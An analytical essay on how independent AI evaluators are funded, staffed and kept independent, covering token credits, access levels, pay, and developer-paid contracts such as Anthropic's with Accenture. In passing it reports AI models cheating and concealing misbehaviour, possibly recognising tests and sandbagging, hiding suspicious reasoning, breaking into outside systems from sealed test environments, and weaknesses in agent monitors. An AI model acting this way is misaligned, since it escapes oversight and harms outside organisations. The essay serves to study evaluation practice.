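Epoch AI used Lean to check proofs automatically and didn't need to know how long a person would take to find one, but METR needs human times to calculate its time horizons. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. Failed attempts cost money without adding a time. If a third of attempts in the example failed after the full eight hours, getting three successes per task would take 4.5 attempts on average and cost $180,000 instead of $120,000.

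METR's supply of long tasks has not kept up with the models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post, notes that 82 of the set's 228 tasks take people four minutes or less. Success on those tasks provides almost no information about a model that can work for hours. The post argues that METR can afford to add longer tasks and should.

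In the comments, METR agrees that the shortage is a real problem but says that long tasks are hard to make for reasons other than money. METR helped build MirrorCode to provide such tasks, but models seem to have partly mastered it while it was still in development. Another commenter writes that "several researcher-years" went into METR's existing data on human completion times, which is incomplete.

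Both sides have a point, but cost alone is a serious obstacle. Paying three people $100 an hour to work for two weeks each on one task would cost $24,000, as much as all 2,000 model runs in the example. Evaluators may have to rely more on experts' estimates of how long a task would take, as METR already does for some tasks. Estimates are cheaper, but they make it harder to be sure how capable a model is.

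### Levels of access

A large budget helps little if the model refuses to attempt the tasks. The kind of access a developer grants determines which conclusions an evaluator can support.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as a customer would | What users can get from the model with its safeguards on |
| Version without safeguards | Request dangerous help and get a real attempt | Whether the model has the ability behind its refusals |
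| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether modest training brings out hidden abilities or removes safeguards |
| Weights and internals | Inspect and alter the numbers that make up the model and the signals inside it | Whether there are internal signs of something its answers conceal, such as recognising a test |
| Training records and internal systems | Read records and logs, interview staff, test the developer's own controls | What the training rewarded, and whether the developer's safeguards work in practice |

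An evaluator doesn't always need the deepest access. The public interface is the right thing to test when checking whether a customer could use a model to plan an attack, because the customer would use it too. Testing a version without safeguards instead shows how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

Testing with only the first two kinds of access is called black-box testing, because the evaluator sees the model's answers but not how it produced them. The evaluator can try only a small share of the possible requests and cannot easily tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back. Some developers also share the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR this text for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final model, a version without safeguards and written answers to questions about risk.

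METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that this was easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before release cannot show whether a model has improved its behaviour or is hiding its misbehaviour better. METR writes that distinguishing the two "requires deep access to internal systems".

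Even a modest conclusion can depend on information that test scores don't provide, such as what the developer rewarded during training. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, with no changes in its design or training incentives that would make it much riskier.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two early attempts at deeper access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too few staff and too little time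 to review all the material themselves, so they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of confidence in an audit and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a funder who wants them would have to pay for research first.

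### Where the compute comes from

An evaluator can buy tokens at the public price, accept free ones from the developer, or run models on computers that it rents or that a government provides. Buying tokens is the simplest arrangement once a model is on sale, and it leaves the evaluator owing the developer nothing, but it does not allow testing before release.

A public supercomputer can run only models whose weights the evaluator has, so it is useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for research on fine-tuning and internals. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, it could host the practice networks and grading software, but the model would still run on computers that the developer controls or approves. A government institute such as UK AISI faces the same constraint, even with a public budget for computing.

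METR lists 15 evaluations of what particular models can do, and marks only three as having no company involvement. All three cover open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Even then, METR had to find a hosting company that would run the model correctly and keep no copy of METR's private tasks.

### Are free tokens a form of payment?

METR accepts free tokens from developers but no other compensation for its risk assessments. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided computing credits to support its research.

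METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice at the time, partly because it routinely used large volumes of tokens. The figure gives some idea of the sums involved, although it measures the thief's use rather than METR's normal spending. Few donors could easily replace an allowance of that size.

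The best reason to call these tokens payment is that METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Without them, it would have to spend donations on tokens or do less work. METR also refuses donations from developers' employees, and it's hard to see why a small gift from an engineer would threaten its independence more than a large allowance of tokens from her employer. The pressure of contract renewal applies to credits too. If the chance of renewal fell by 40 points, as in the earlier example, an evaluator that used $600,000 of credits a year would expect to lose $240,000 of them.

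On the other side, tokens that an evaluator spends on testing the developer's own model resemble the samples that a factory hands to an inspector. Nobody can take them as salary, and they cost the developer less than their list price. Making evaluators pay would also exclude the poorest of them and send donors' money to the companies under test. The strongest point seems to be that paying would not free the evaluator from the developer, which could still refuse access to its next model, and before release that access is worth more than the tokens.

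What the tokens are used for probably matters more than what they are called. Free use of an unreleased model for testing is mainly a form of access, while free tokens for an evaluator's general research and daily programming are income in kind. An evaluator that accepts both could publish the yearly dollar value of each, by developer, and buy the tokens for its general work itself.

The evaluator could also set aside money to buy tokens after release and repeat some of its runs as an ordinary customer. Repeating a tenth of the runs in the example would cost $2,400. If the model on sale did much better or worse than the version the developer had supplied for free, the evaluator would know to recheck its original finding.

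## Hiring and keeping people who can do the testing

The example budget included four people, at $100 an hour each, to keep the runs working and check the results. That is about $200,000 a year full-time, which is probably too little for someone with experience testing frontier models. Evaluators have had trouble finding such people even when they had the money to pay them.

### What a team has to be able to do

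An evaluation team needs at least five skills. Lacking any of them tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a tester's mistake often looks like the model failing at a task.

| Skill | What it is for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Finding the prompts, tools and number of attempts that bring out a model's best work | The model fails at tasks it could do with a better setup |
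| Software engineering | Building the practice networks, scaffolds and scoring software | A broken tool stops the model, and the team records a failure |
| Experimental design | Choosing the tasks, the number of runs and the rule for scoring cheating | Ten runs miss an attack that works one time in fifty |
| Biology or security | Writing tasks that matter to a real attacker, and judging the answers | The test leaves out the step where an attacker most needs help |
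| Knowledge of how models are trained | Asking what training rewarded and whether the model's written reasoning is reliable | The team trusts reasoning that training has taught the model to tidy up |

Experiments get harder to design as the systems being tested become more complex. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

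Checking a developer's safety practices takes different skills. *Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people experienced in AI assurance, which covers audits and impact assessments as well as model testing. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but not on how much of each. Kalkar and colleagues add interviewing skills, which matter when evaluators question a developer's staff. Few people have all these skills, so a very small evaluator has to narrow its scope or borrow specialists.

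A little arithmetic shows what a weak team costs the reader of its report. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Let s be the chance that the team brings the ability out if it is there, and assume that the team never reports an ability the model lacks. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-s)}{0.2\,(1-s)+0.8}$$

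Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain ability, and two teams test for it and both report that they found no evidence of it. If the first team is strong enough to find the ability 90% of the time when it is there, the chance that the model has it drops to about 2%. If the second team would find it only 40% of the time, the chance is still 13%, not much better than before the test.

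In the worst case s is zero. For example, Beth Barnes of METR told 80,000 Hours that a model that reasons at length before answering might recognise one of METR's tests and deliberately do a mediocre job. The test would then give the same result for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Barnes did not think this was likely at the time, but a team can check for it only by seeing the model's reasoning and knowing whether training pressured the model to make that reasoning look innocent.

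Evaluators rarely know their own error rates. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, where laboratories receive samples with known answers, sometimes mixed into ordinary casework so the analyst can't tell them apart. An AI version could give a team several models, one of them trained to hide a known ability, and count how often the team finds it. A funder could reasonably ask for that figure before paying for an evaluation.

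### The shortage

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that by September 2026, METR's most immediate concern was that the number of people able to evaluate frontier systems was growing too slowly. Barnes had earlier told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

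NTIA's *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* already quoted a comment from Anthropic that "red teaming talent currently resides within private AI labs", and listed hiring into government as one way to help.

Plenty of newcomers want to enter the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. The field seems to be short of people who have already run difficult evaluations. Newcomers need their supervision, so spending on training will take time to produce evaluators who can lead a team.

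The shortage gets worse as AI models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a task tells evaluators most when its difficulty is close to the limit of what current models can do. As that limit rises, fewer experts can write a suitable task, and adding more ordinary staff doesn't help much. In the paper's model, the cost of each new task rises faster and faster as AI models improve. This pattern comes from an assumption about how rare the best experts are, so the paper's model can't prove it, but METR's difficulty in finding enough long tasks is consistent with it.

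### What the competition pays

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who runs its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus equity. This is a senior post, and most researchers would earn less. UK AISI's advertisements for technical staff in 2025 offered packages from £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $190,000), depending on seniority. The General Schedule, which sets pay for most white-collar US federal employees, had a ceiling of $195,200 that year, just over a third of the OpenAI salary.

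Equity is the hardest part of a developer's pay for evaluators to match. Suppose a developer pays a researcher $300,000 a year in salary and another $300,000 in shares. An evaluator that matches the salary offers only half the total, and less than half if the company's value rises. Employees usually receive their shares over several years, so a researcher who leaves early also gives up the rest. A non-profit has no shares to offer, and paying evaluation staff in shares of a company they test would create a conflict of interest.

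METR competes with developers for staff. In a fundraising post, it said that growing its team was the main constraint on doing more and better research, and that its recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising" because developers' pay was rising so fast. Barnes's later remark suggests that money was only part of the difficulty. A good candidate may prefer a developer for its computing power or the chance to work on the newest models, however much METR offers.

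Higher pay also means a smaller team if the budget is fixed. If taxes, benefits and office costs add a quarter to each salary, the $2 million contract in the earlier example would pay for five people at $300,000 each, or three at $450,000. With three people, the evaluator would probably have to give up one of the skills in the table.

### How governments get round pay limits

A government can keep its ordinary pay scale and add an allowance for scarce skills, as UK AISI does. At the top grade in its 2025 advertisements, the £145,000 total was made up of £68,770 in ordinary salary and £76,230 in technical allowance. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its team, built since November 2023, as one of the largest in the world for safety evaluation. That is the institute's own claim, and a large team doesn't prove that the best people stay, but it suggests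 that a government can recruit while paying far less than a developer.

Governments can also staff evaluations through secondment. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, renewable for two more. The agency and the home employer agree on who pays. For-profit companies can't lend staff under the Act, which prevents a developer's employees from judging their own company's model while on loan but also excludes many of the people with the most relevant experience. Borrowed experts may also return to their employers soon after learning how the institute works.

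A government can also hire a contractor, whose staff are not on the federal pay scale. When the US institute chose Scale AI in 2025, the two agreed to develop tests together, and Scale AI would then run them for developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and slow. Scale AI is promoting its own product here, but the federal pay ceiling lends its argument some support.

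An institute that stops running tests may lose the ability to tell whether its contractor runs them well. It also has no control over who owns the contractor. In June 2025, four months after the announcement, the frontier model developer Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

Kalkar and colleagues would put the body that licenses and oversees private evaluators outside government if necessary, partly to escape salary caps.

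### Friends, shares and former employers

Kalkar and colleagues, citing Groves and colleagues, describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff. They also cite September 2026 work on third-party assessment by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, and Bogen and her co-authors fear that this "monoculture" will weaken scrutiny.

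People move between AI companies and evaluators in both directions. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. In mid-2025 Tomek Korbak was at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, and both later joined OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI fired them along with a third employee. CNBC reports that Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

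Whoever is right, the episode suggests that these ties can also help an evaluator. A former colleague who trusts her may tell her about a problem that isn't in any document. Balesni wrote that people still at OpenAI were afraid to speak to third parties. If so, an evaluator with no connections there may learn even less from interviews.

Financial ties are easier to judge. If the share price falls by a tenth, an evaluator who still holds $1 million of shares in a former employer loses $100,000, a third of a $300,000 salary. The usual remedy is recusal, but recusing two people from a team of six removes a third of its staff, and perhaps the only two who know how that developer trains its models. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares at once. An evaluator may therefore have to plan around the conflict for years.

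An evaluator's hope of a future job with the developer leaves no such record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions contractual cooling-off periods, which restrict where evaluators can work afterwards, as a way to protect a developer's secrets. A one- or two-year ban on joining the assessed company would also reduce the influence of that hope. But it would make evaluation a less attractive career, so employers might have to pay more to recruit evaluators.

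An evaluator is also more independent if it can survive without the developer's goodwill. Someone commenting on behalf of Redwood Research in the forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* wrote that losing official relationships with developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". That loss could threaten the survival of an organisation whose main work is testing models before release.

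### Shared views, and the case for insiders

Low pay may strengthen the shared outlook. People who choose a non-profit over a developer's offer often do so because they are convinced that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Transformer describes how researchers with that worry built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and suggests they may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* is harsher, and calls evaluation organisations an ideal place for people who fear extinction but don't want to say so publicly.

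This could bias a finding in either direction. Friendship with a developer's staff probably encourages leniency, while fear of catastrophe encourages alarm. The effect on what a team tests is easier to predict. A team that worries about AI escaping human control will test for that and may never look at fraud or discrimination. Kalkar and colleagues similarly complain that the laws now taking shape concentrate on catastrophic risk.

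The evidence for harm from a shared outlook is much weaker than the evidence on who pays. Groves and colleagues spoke to 15 people, and the work on entanglement describes relationships. Neither compares what insiders and outsiders find when they test the same model, a comparison that would show whether background changes the result.

Still, evaluators have a reason to hire insiders, because some of the evidence is hard to judge without their background. METR wants to stay close to frontier safety research because developers' safety arguments depend on details of training. For example, if a developer penalised suspicious-looking reasoning during training, the model may have learned to leave it out. Someone who has trained models would ask about this before accepting harmless-looking reasoning as evidence of good behaviour, but an auditor from another industry might not.

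That part of the work probably needs an insider, but other parts don't. A statistician can see that ten runs are too few, and a financial auditor can see that the company picked which records the evaluators read. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their question, their methods and the evidence they need before testing begins. A reader from outside the field could then check whether the conclusion follows from the plan, even without being able to write the test. Since insiders are scarce, it seems best to have them do the work that only they can do and have people with no friends at the developer check it.

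Professional certification might eventually widen the pool of evaluators. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed would probably welcome some form of it, but they disagreed about who should issue certificates and warned that it wouldn't solve every problem. An exam written by today's evaluators could also exclude people who don't share their assumptions.

### How many people are enough

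In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to an employee's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotate them, and said that six people with an employee's access would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

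A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is a large team for this field, and its work comes to around 500 person-days. METR's three-week assessment inside Anthropic took one person about 15 working days. The six-day investigation at OpenAI had three people on site, or 18 person-days, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI had at first invited them for only two days.

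Whether six evaluators are enough depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a developer produces 2,000 relevant records a week and each takes ten minutes to read. If the six each spend half of a 40-hour week reading, they can read 720 records. If a fault affects 5% of the records, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, so one person could find it in about ten hours. If the only sign of a problem is in a single record, the six have a 36% chance of reading it that week.

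Six people can therefore check whether a company usually follows its own procedures, as long as they choose the sample themselves. Krell is right that they can't promise that nothing serious has happened, and a team of this size shouldn't claim that in its report.

AI agents could read all 2,000 records, as they read much of the material at OpenAI. The investigators there described the agents' judgment and reliability as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, or left out key details. Agents will probably improve, but the people in charge still need a way to know how much the agents miss.

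One way to check the agents' work is to have a person reread a random sample of the records the agents have cleared. If the person rereads 100 and finds no problems, the agents could still have missed a problem in up to 3% of the records, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a set of 10,000, that is up to 300 records. Rereading 1,000 and finding no problems lowers the limit to 0.3%, or 30 records. At ten minutes per record, rereading 1,000 would take one person about four weeks, while reading the full set would take 42.

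The saving is large, but it depends on a reader who can recognise a problem. The agents also don't help much if they come from the same developer as the model under investigation, because the two may share weaknesses that lead the agents to overlook the behaviour the evaluators are looking for. An evaluator can reduce that risk by using another company's model for the first reading and by hiding known cases among the records to see whether the agents find them.

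## Taking payment from the developer being tested

A team of six experienced evaluators is expensive, and the developer whose model they test can usually afford it more easily than anyone else. Some evaluators therefore charge the developer a fee, much as accountants charge the companies they audit. Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings suggests that this arrangement tends to produce milder findings. But if evaluators refuse the fee, some of the testing it would have funded may never happen.

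### How a paid engagement works

The developer usually chooses the evaluator. Experts have questioned evaluators' independence for this reason, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. OpenAI also approves the individual members of some of its assessors' teams, as Mother Jones reported in November.

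The two sides then agree on the scope, which covers the model version, the dangers to look for, the evaluator's access and the deadline. thezvi describes one such scope, under which Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

A fixed fee gives the evaluator a financial reason to stop once it has something to report. On the earlier assumptions of a $300,000 salary and a quarter more for taxes, benefits and office costs, six people working for four months would cost an evaluator $750,000. If it spends another $50,000 on computing and charges $900,000, it makes a profit of $100,000. Two more weeks of work by the whole team would cost about $87,000, which is most of that profit. A daily rate avoids this incentive, although the developer will probably insist on a maximum. One compromise is a fixed fee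 plus a reserve of paid days that the evaluator alone decides whether to use.

The timing of payment also matters. Suppose the developer holds back $300,000, a third of the fee, until it accepts the report. It can then delay that payment by disputing the wording of a finding. The fee partly depends on the result in practice, even though the contract doesn't make it do so. Paying on fixed dates avoids this problem.

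The developer normally reads the evaluator's draft for factual errors and confidential information, whether or not it is paying for the evaluation. For example, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

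Developers release new models every few months, so an evaluator they pay may be negotiating its next contract while still finishing its last report.

### The case for charging the developer

The most obvious advantage is speed, because a developer can sign a contract without waiting for a parliament to vote or a foundation to review an application. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic announced a paid agreement with Accenture six days later. By contrast, Gujarat's pollution regulator waited three years for a court to approve its reforms.

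It also seems fair that the company creating a risk should pay for someone to examine it, rather than taxpayers or donors. The argument is weaker when payment is voluntary, because a developer that hires nobody saves the fee, avoids delaying its release and runs no risk of an embarrassing report. The cost then falls on careful companies and not on the careless ones, whose models most need testing. Only a rule that applied to every developer would reliably put the cost on those who create the risk.

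Payment may also give evaluators closer access. A company spending $900,000 on an assessment has some reason to make staff available and answer questions promptly, so that it gets its money's worth. There were signs of this in credit rating, but it is less clear whether it happens in AI, as Anthropic's dealings with its evaluators show below.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the evaluator Apollo Research explains why it charges for its work. It wants evaluation to become an industry like larger, well-established ones, and believes evaluators should receive fair compensation. It generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms to look promising.

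Under its conflict-of-interest policy, Apollo does not accept:

- payment that depends on the outcome of its work;
- grants or investments from an organisation that it tests or expects to test, outside the contract for that work;
- work that would misrepresent its research.

It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

Apollo bans side grants, so a client's money should reach it only through a contract for a particular piece of work. METR instead refuses fees but accepts free tokens. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens. Free tokens for general research might well break Apollo's rule, though its published policy doesn't mention them.

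The ban on grants from organisations that Apollo tests also doesn't clearly cover money that comes through an intermediary, such as Apollo's grant from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

Apollo has published only some details of its policy, and the published rules don't limit how much of its income may come from one client. If an evaluator with 20 staff earned 60% of its income from one developer, it would have to cut about 12 jobs if that client left, compared with three for a client that provided 15%. A limit would help, but it would be hard to keep with so few customers. An evaluator whose only clients are five developers must get at least 20% of its income from one of them.

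The fair market value of an evaluation is hard to establish because, with only a handful of buyers and sellers, there is hardly a market price to compare a fee with. A fee far above cost would amount to a gift, so an evaluator that wants to show it isn't taking gifts could publish its costs beside its fees.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The work includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) had reported in January that Accenture was buying Faculty,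 a British start-up with about 400 staff that had worked closely with the government.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. These are forecasts of investment, not fees. Spread evenly, the money would come to at least $200 million a year from each company, while the Frontier Model Forum's grants came to a little over $5 million. Even a tenth of the expected investment could train many evaluators, who are in very short supply.

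Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for in-house safety evaluation, citing the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It had proposed this in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

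The agreement allows Accenture to work for other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Anthropic expects developers to eventually work with several evaluators at once.

Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude to help businesses move from trying AI to using it in production. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

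Accenture therefore earns money by installing the product it will judge. If Faculty found Claude dangerous, Accenture's consultants would find it harder to sell projects that rely on it. This conflict would exist even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. In the renewal model, the value at stake would have to include the consulting business as well as the evaluation contract. If a harsh report cut the chance of renewing a $10 million evaluation contract by 40 percentage points, Accenture would expect to lose $4 million. If its Claude consulting brought in $500 million a year, a 1% fall would cost it $5 million.

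Faculty's position inside Accenture makes the two businesses harder to separate. Under the terms of the purchase, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer.

Accenture's partnership with OpenAI may give it less reason to favour Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced that partnership days before a similar one with Anthropic. A firm that installs both companies' models has less to lose from a finding against either one. It still has a reason to avoid findings that would put its clients off advanced AI altogether, and the leading models probably share some of the most serious dangers.

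### Objections, and what has happened since

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers objected in an open letter, arguing, among other things, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Tom's Guide cited the joint business group as a reason to doubt that Accenture qualifies.

*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article published in Financial Express in November, compares the companies' approach to a drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators and decides which findings to publish. Drug companies do fund many trials of their own products and often choose the investigators, but a regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. In most countries, nobody has comparable power over the release of an AI model.

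Anthropic essentially argues that direct payment is a stopgap, because no pooled or public fund was ready to pay and waiting for one would have meant less testing. That is a reasonable defence of paying someone, but it doesn't explain the choice of Accenture, since Anthropic could have paid a firm whose business doesn't include installing Claude. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because Accenture understands how businesses use AI. This knowledge is probably useful for testing safeguards, but Accenture has it because of the same consulting work that creates the conflict of interest.

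The choice became harder to defend on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that they should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's post also names Accenture as an evaluator. On a narrow reading, Accenture passes, because a consultancy of its size could survive losing Anthropic's business. But a firm can badly want to keep a client it doesn't need, so the open letter's condition seems the better test.

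Accenture had also received less access than the September announcement suggested. Anthropic had described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but by mid-October only METR had that access. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR is on the highest, while evaluators on the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

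METR refused a fee and got the deepest access, which counts against the claim that payment brings access. One case can't settle the question, because METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and that familiarity may have mattered more than money. But it does show that an evaluator can get deep access to a developer without charging it.

Developers can also be more guarded with an evaluator that has several clients. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally keeps the design of its models from METR's team because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. An evaluator that works for rival developers to depend less on any one of them may therefore get less information from each.

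### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The Accenture agreement was at least public from the start. Epoch AI presented its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. On 20 December, it disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the questions. OpenAI announced the same day that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI later confirmed that OpenAI also had most of the answers.

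Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, apologised in January 2025 in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He explained that Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians writing the questions. Epoch AI had told only some of them that an AI company was providing money, and it hadn't named the company, so a mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI had no chance to do so. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the questions.

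None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the questions. When Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between that score and OpenAI's doesn't prove cheating either, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of questions. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on the questions.

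The 50 questions that Epoch AI kept from OpenAI provide a partial check, because a model that had seen the other 250 in training should do better on those than on the 50. But 50 questions is a small sample, so for a model that scores around 25%, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two sets. The comparison would probably reveal heavy cheating but could easily miss a smaller advantage.

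Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors upfront who was paying, who would see the data and what it was for. It now also lists its larger paid projects for AI companies. Its 2026 test, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids leaked answers by starting with problems that nobody had solved.

The most damaging term in the FrontierMath deal was probably the one that kept the funding secret. An evaluator loses little by refusing such a term, unless the developer cares more about secrecy than about getting the test.

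### Who answers for a contractor's mistake?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed off, and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations. ITPro attributes the misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to Irregular, a security-testing firm. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that evaluators in tests like these sometimes reduce or remove the safeguards that normally stop a model from writing malicious software. The isolation of the test environment then becomes the main protection for everyone else.

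These incidents show how hiring a contractor divides responsibility. The developer chooses the firm and supplies the model, the firm builds the test environment, and the organisation whose systems the model enters may have no contract with either of them. The incidents are not evidence that payment makes evaluators lenient, because a government institute or a donor-funded group could also set up a test network badly.

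The developer should probably be the first party liable to the affected organisation. The developer decides whether a model with weakened safeguards leaves its control, and is usually the only party that can pay for serious damage. If a contract limits the evaluator's liability to its $900,000 fee and the damage is $5 million, somebody else has to cover the remaining $4.1 million. Anthropic took a similar view of the Accenture agreement when it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". A developer that pays in full can still recover some of the money from the evaluator, or require it to carry insurance.

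However, an evaluator that fears the developer will sue to recover the money has one more reason to write a favourable report. Both companies may also prefer to keep the mistake quiet. The contract should therefore specify who will tell the affected organisation and how quickly, and neither company should pay the investigator. METR, which takes no fee, is investigating Anthropic's incidents.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, some internal testing. It then strengthened its test infrastructure and set new requirements for outside organisations that run high-risk tests. The outside tests have since resumed. When several developers depend on the same few contractors, one contractor's mistake can interrupt testing across much of the industry, and there may be nobody else to hire.

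### What a contract can fix

A carefully written contract deals with several of these conflicts, though most of the remedies leave something behind.

| Conflict | Term that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The fee depends on the finding | Payment on fixed dates, whatever the result | The developer decides whether to renew |
| The funding is secret | Publication of the main terms when both sides sign | Readers must still judge how much the money matters |
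| The developer gives money outside the contract | A ban on side grants, like Apollo's | Other business with the evaluator's parent company |
| Staff own shares in the developer | Recusal | Hopes of a future job there |
| The developer holds the test's answers | A set of questions that only the evaluator sees | A small set catches only large differences |
| The developer narrows the scope | A public list of what the evaluator requested and did not get | The developer can still refuse the request |

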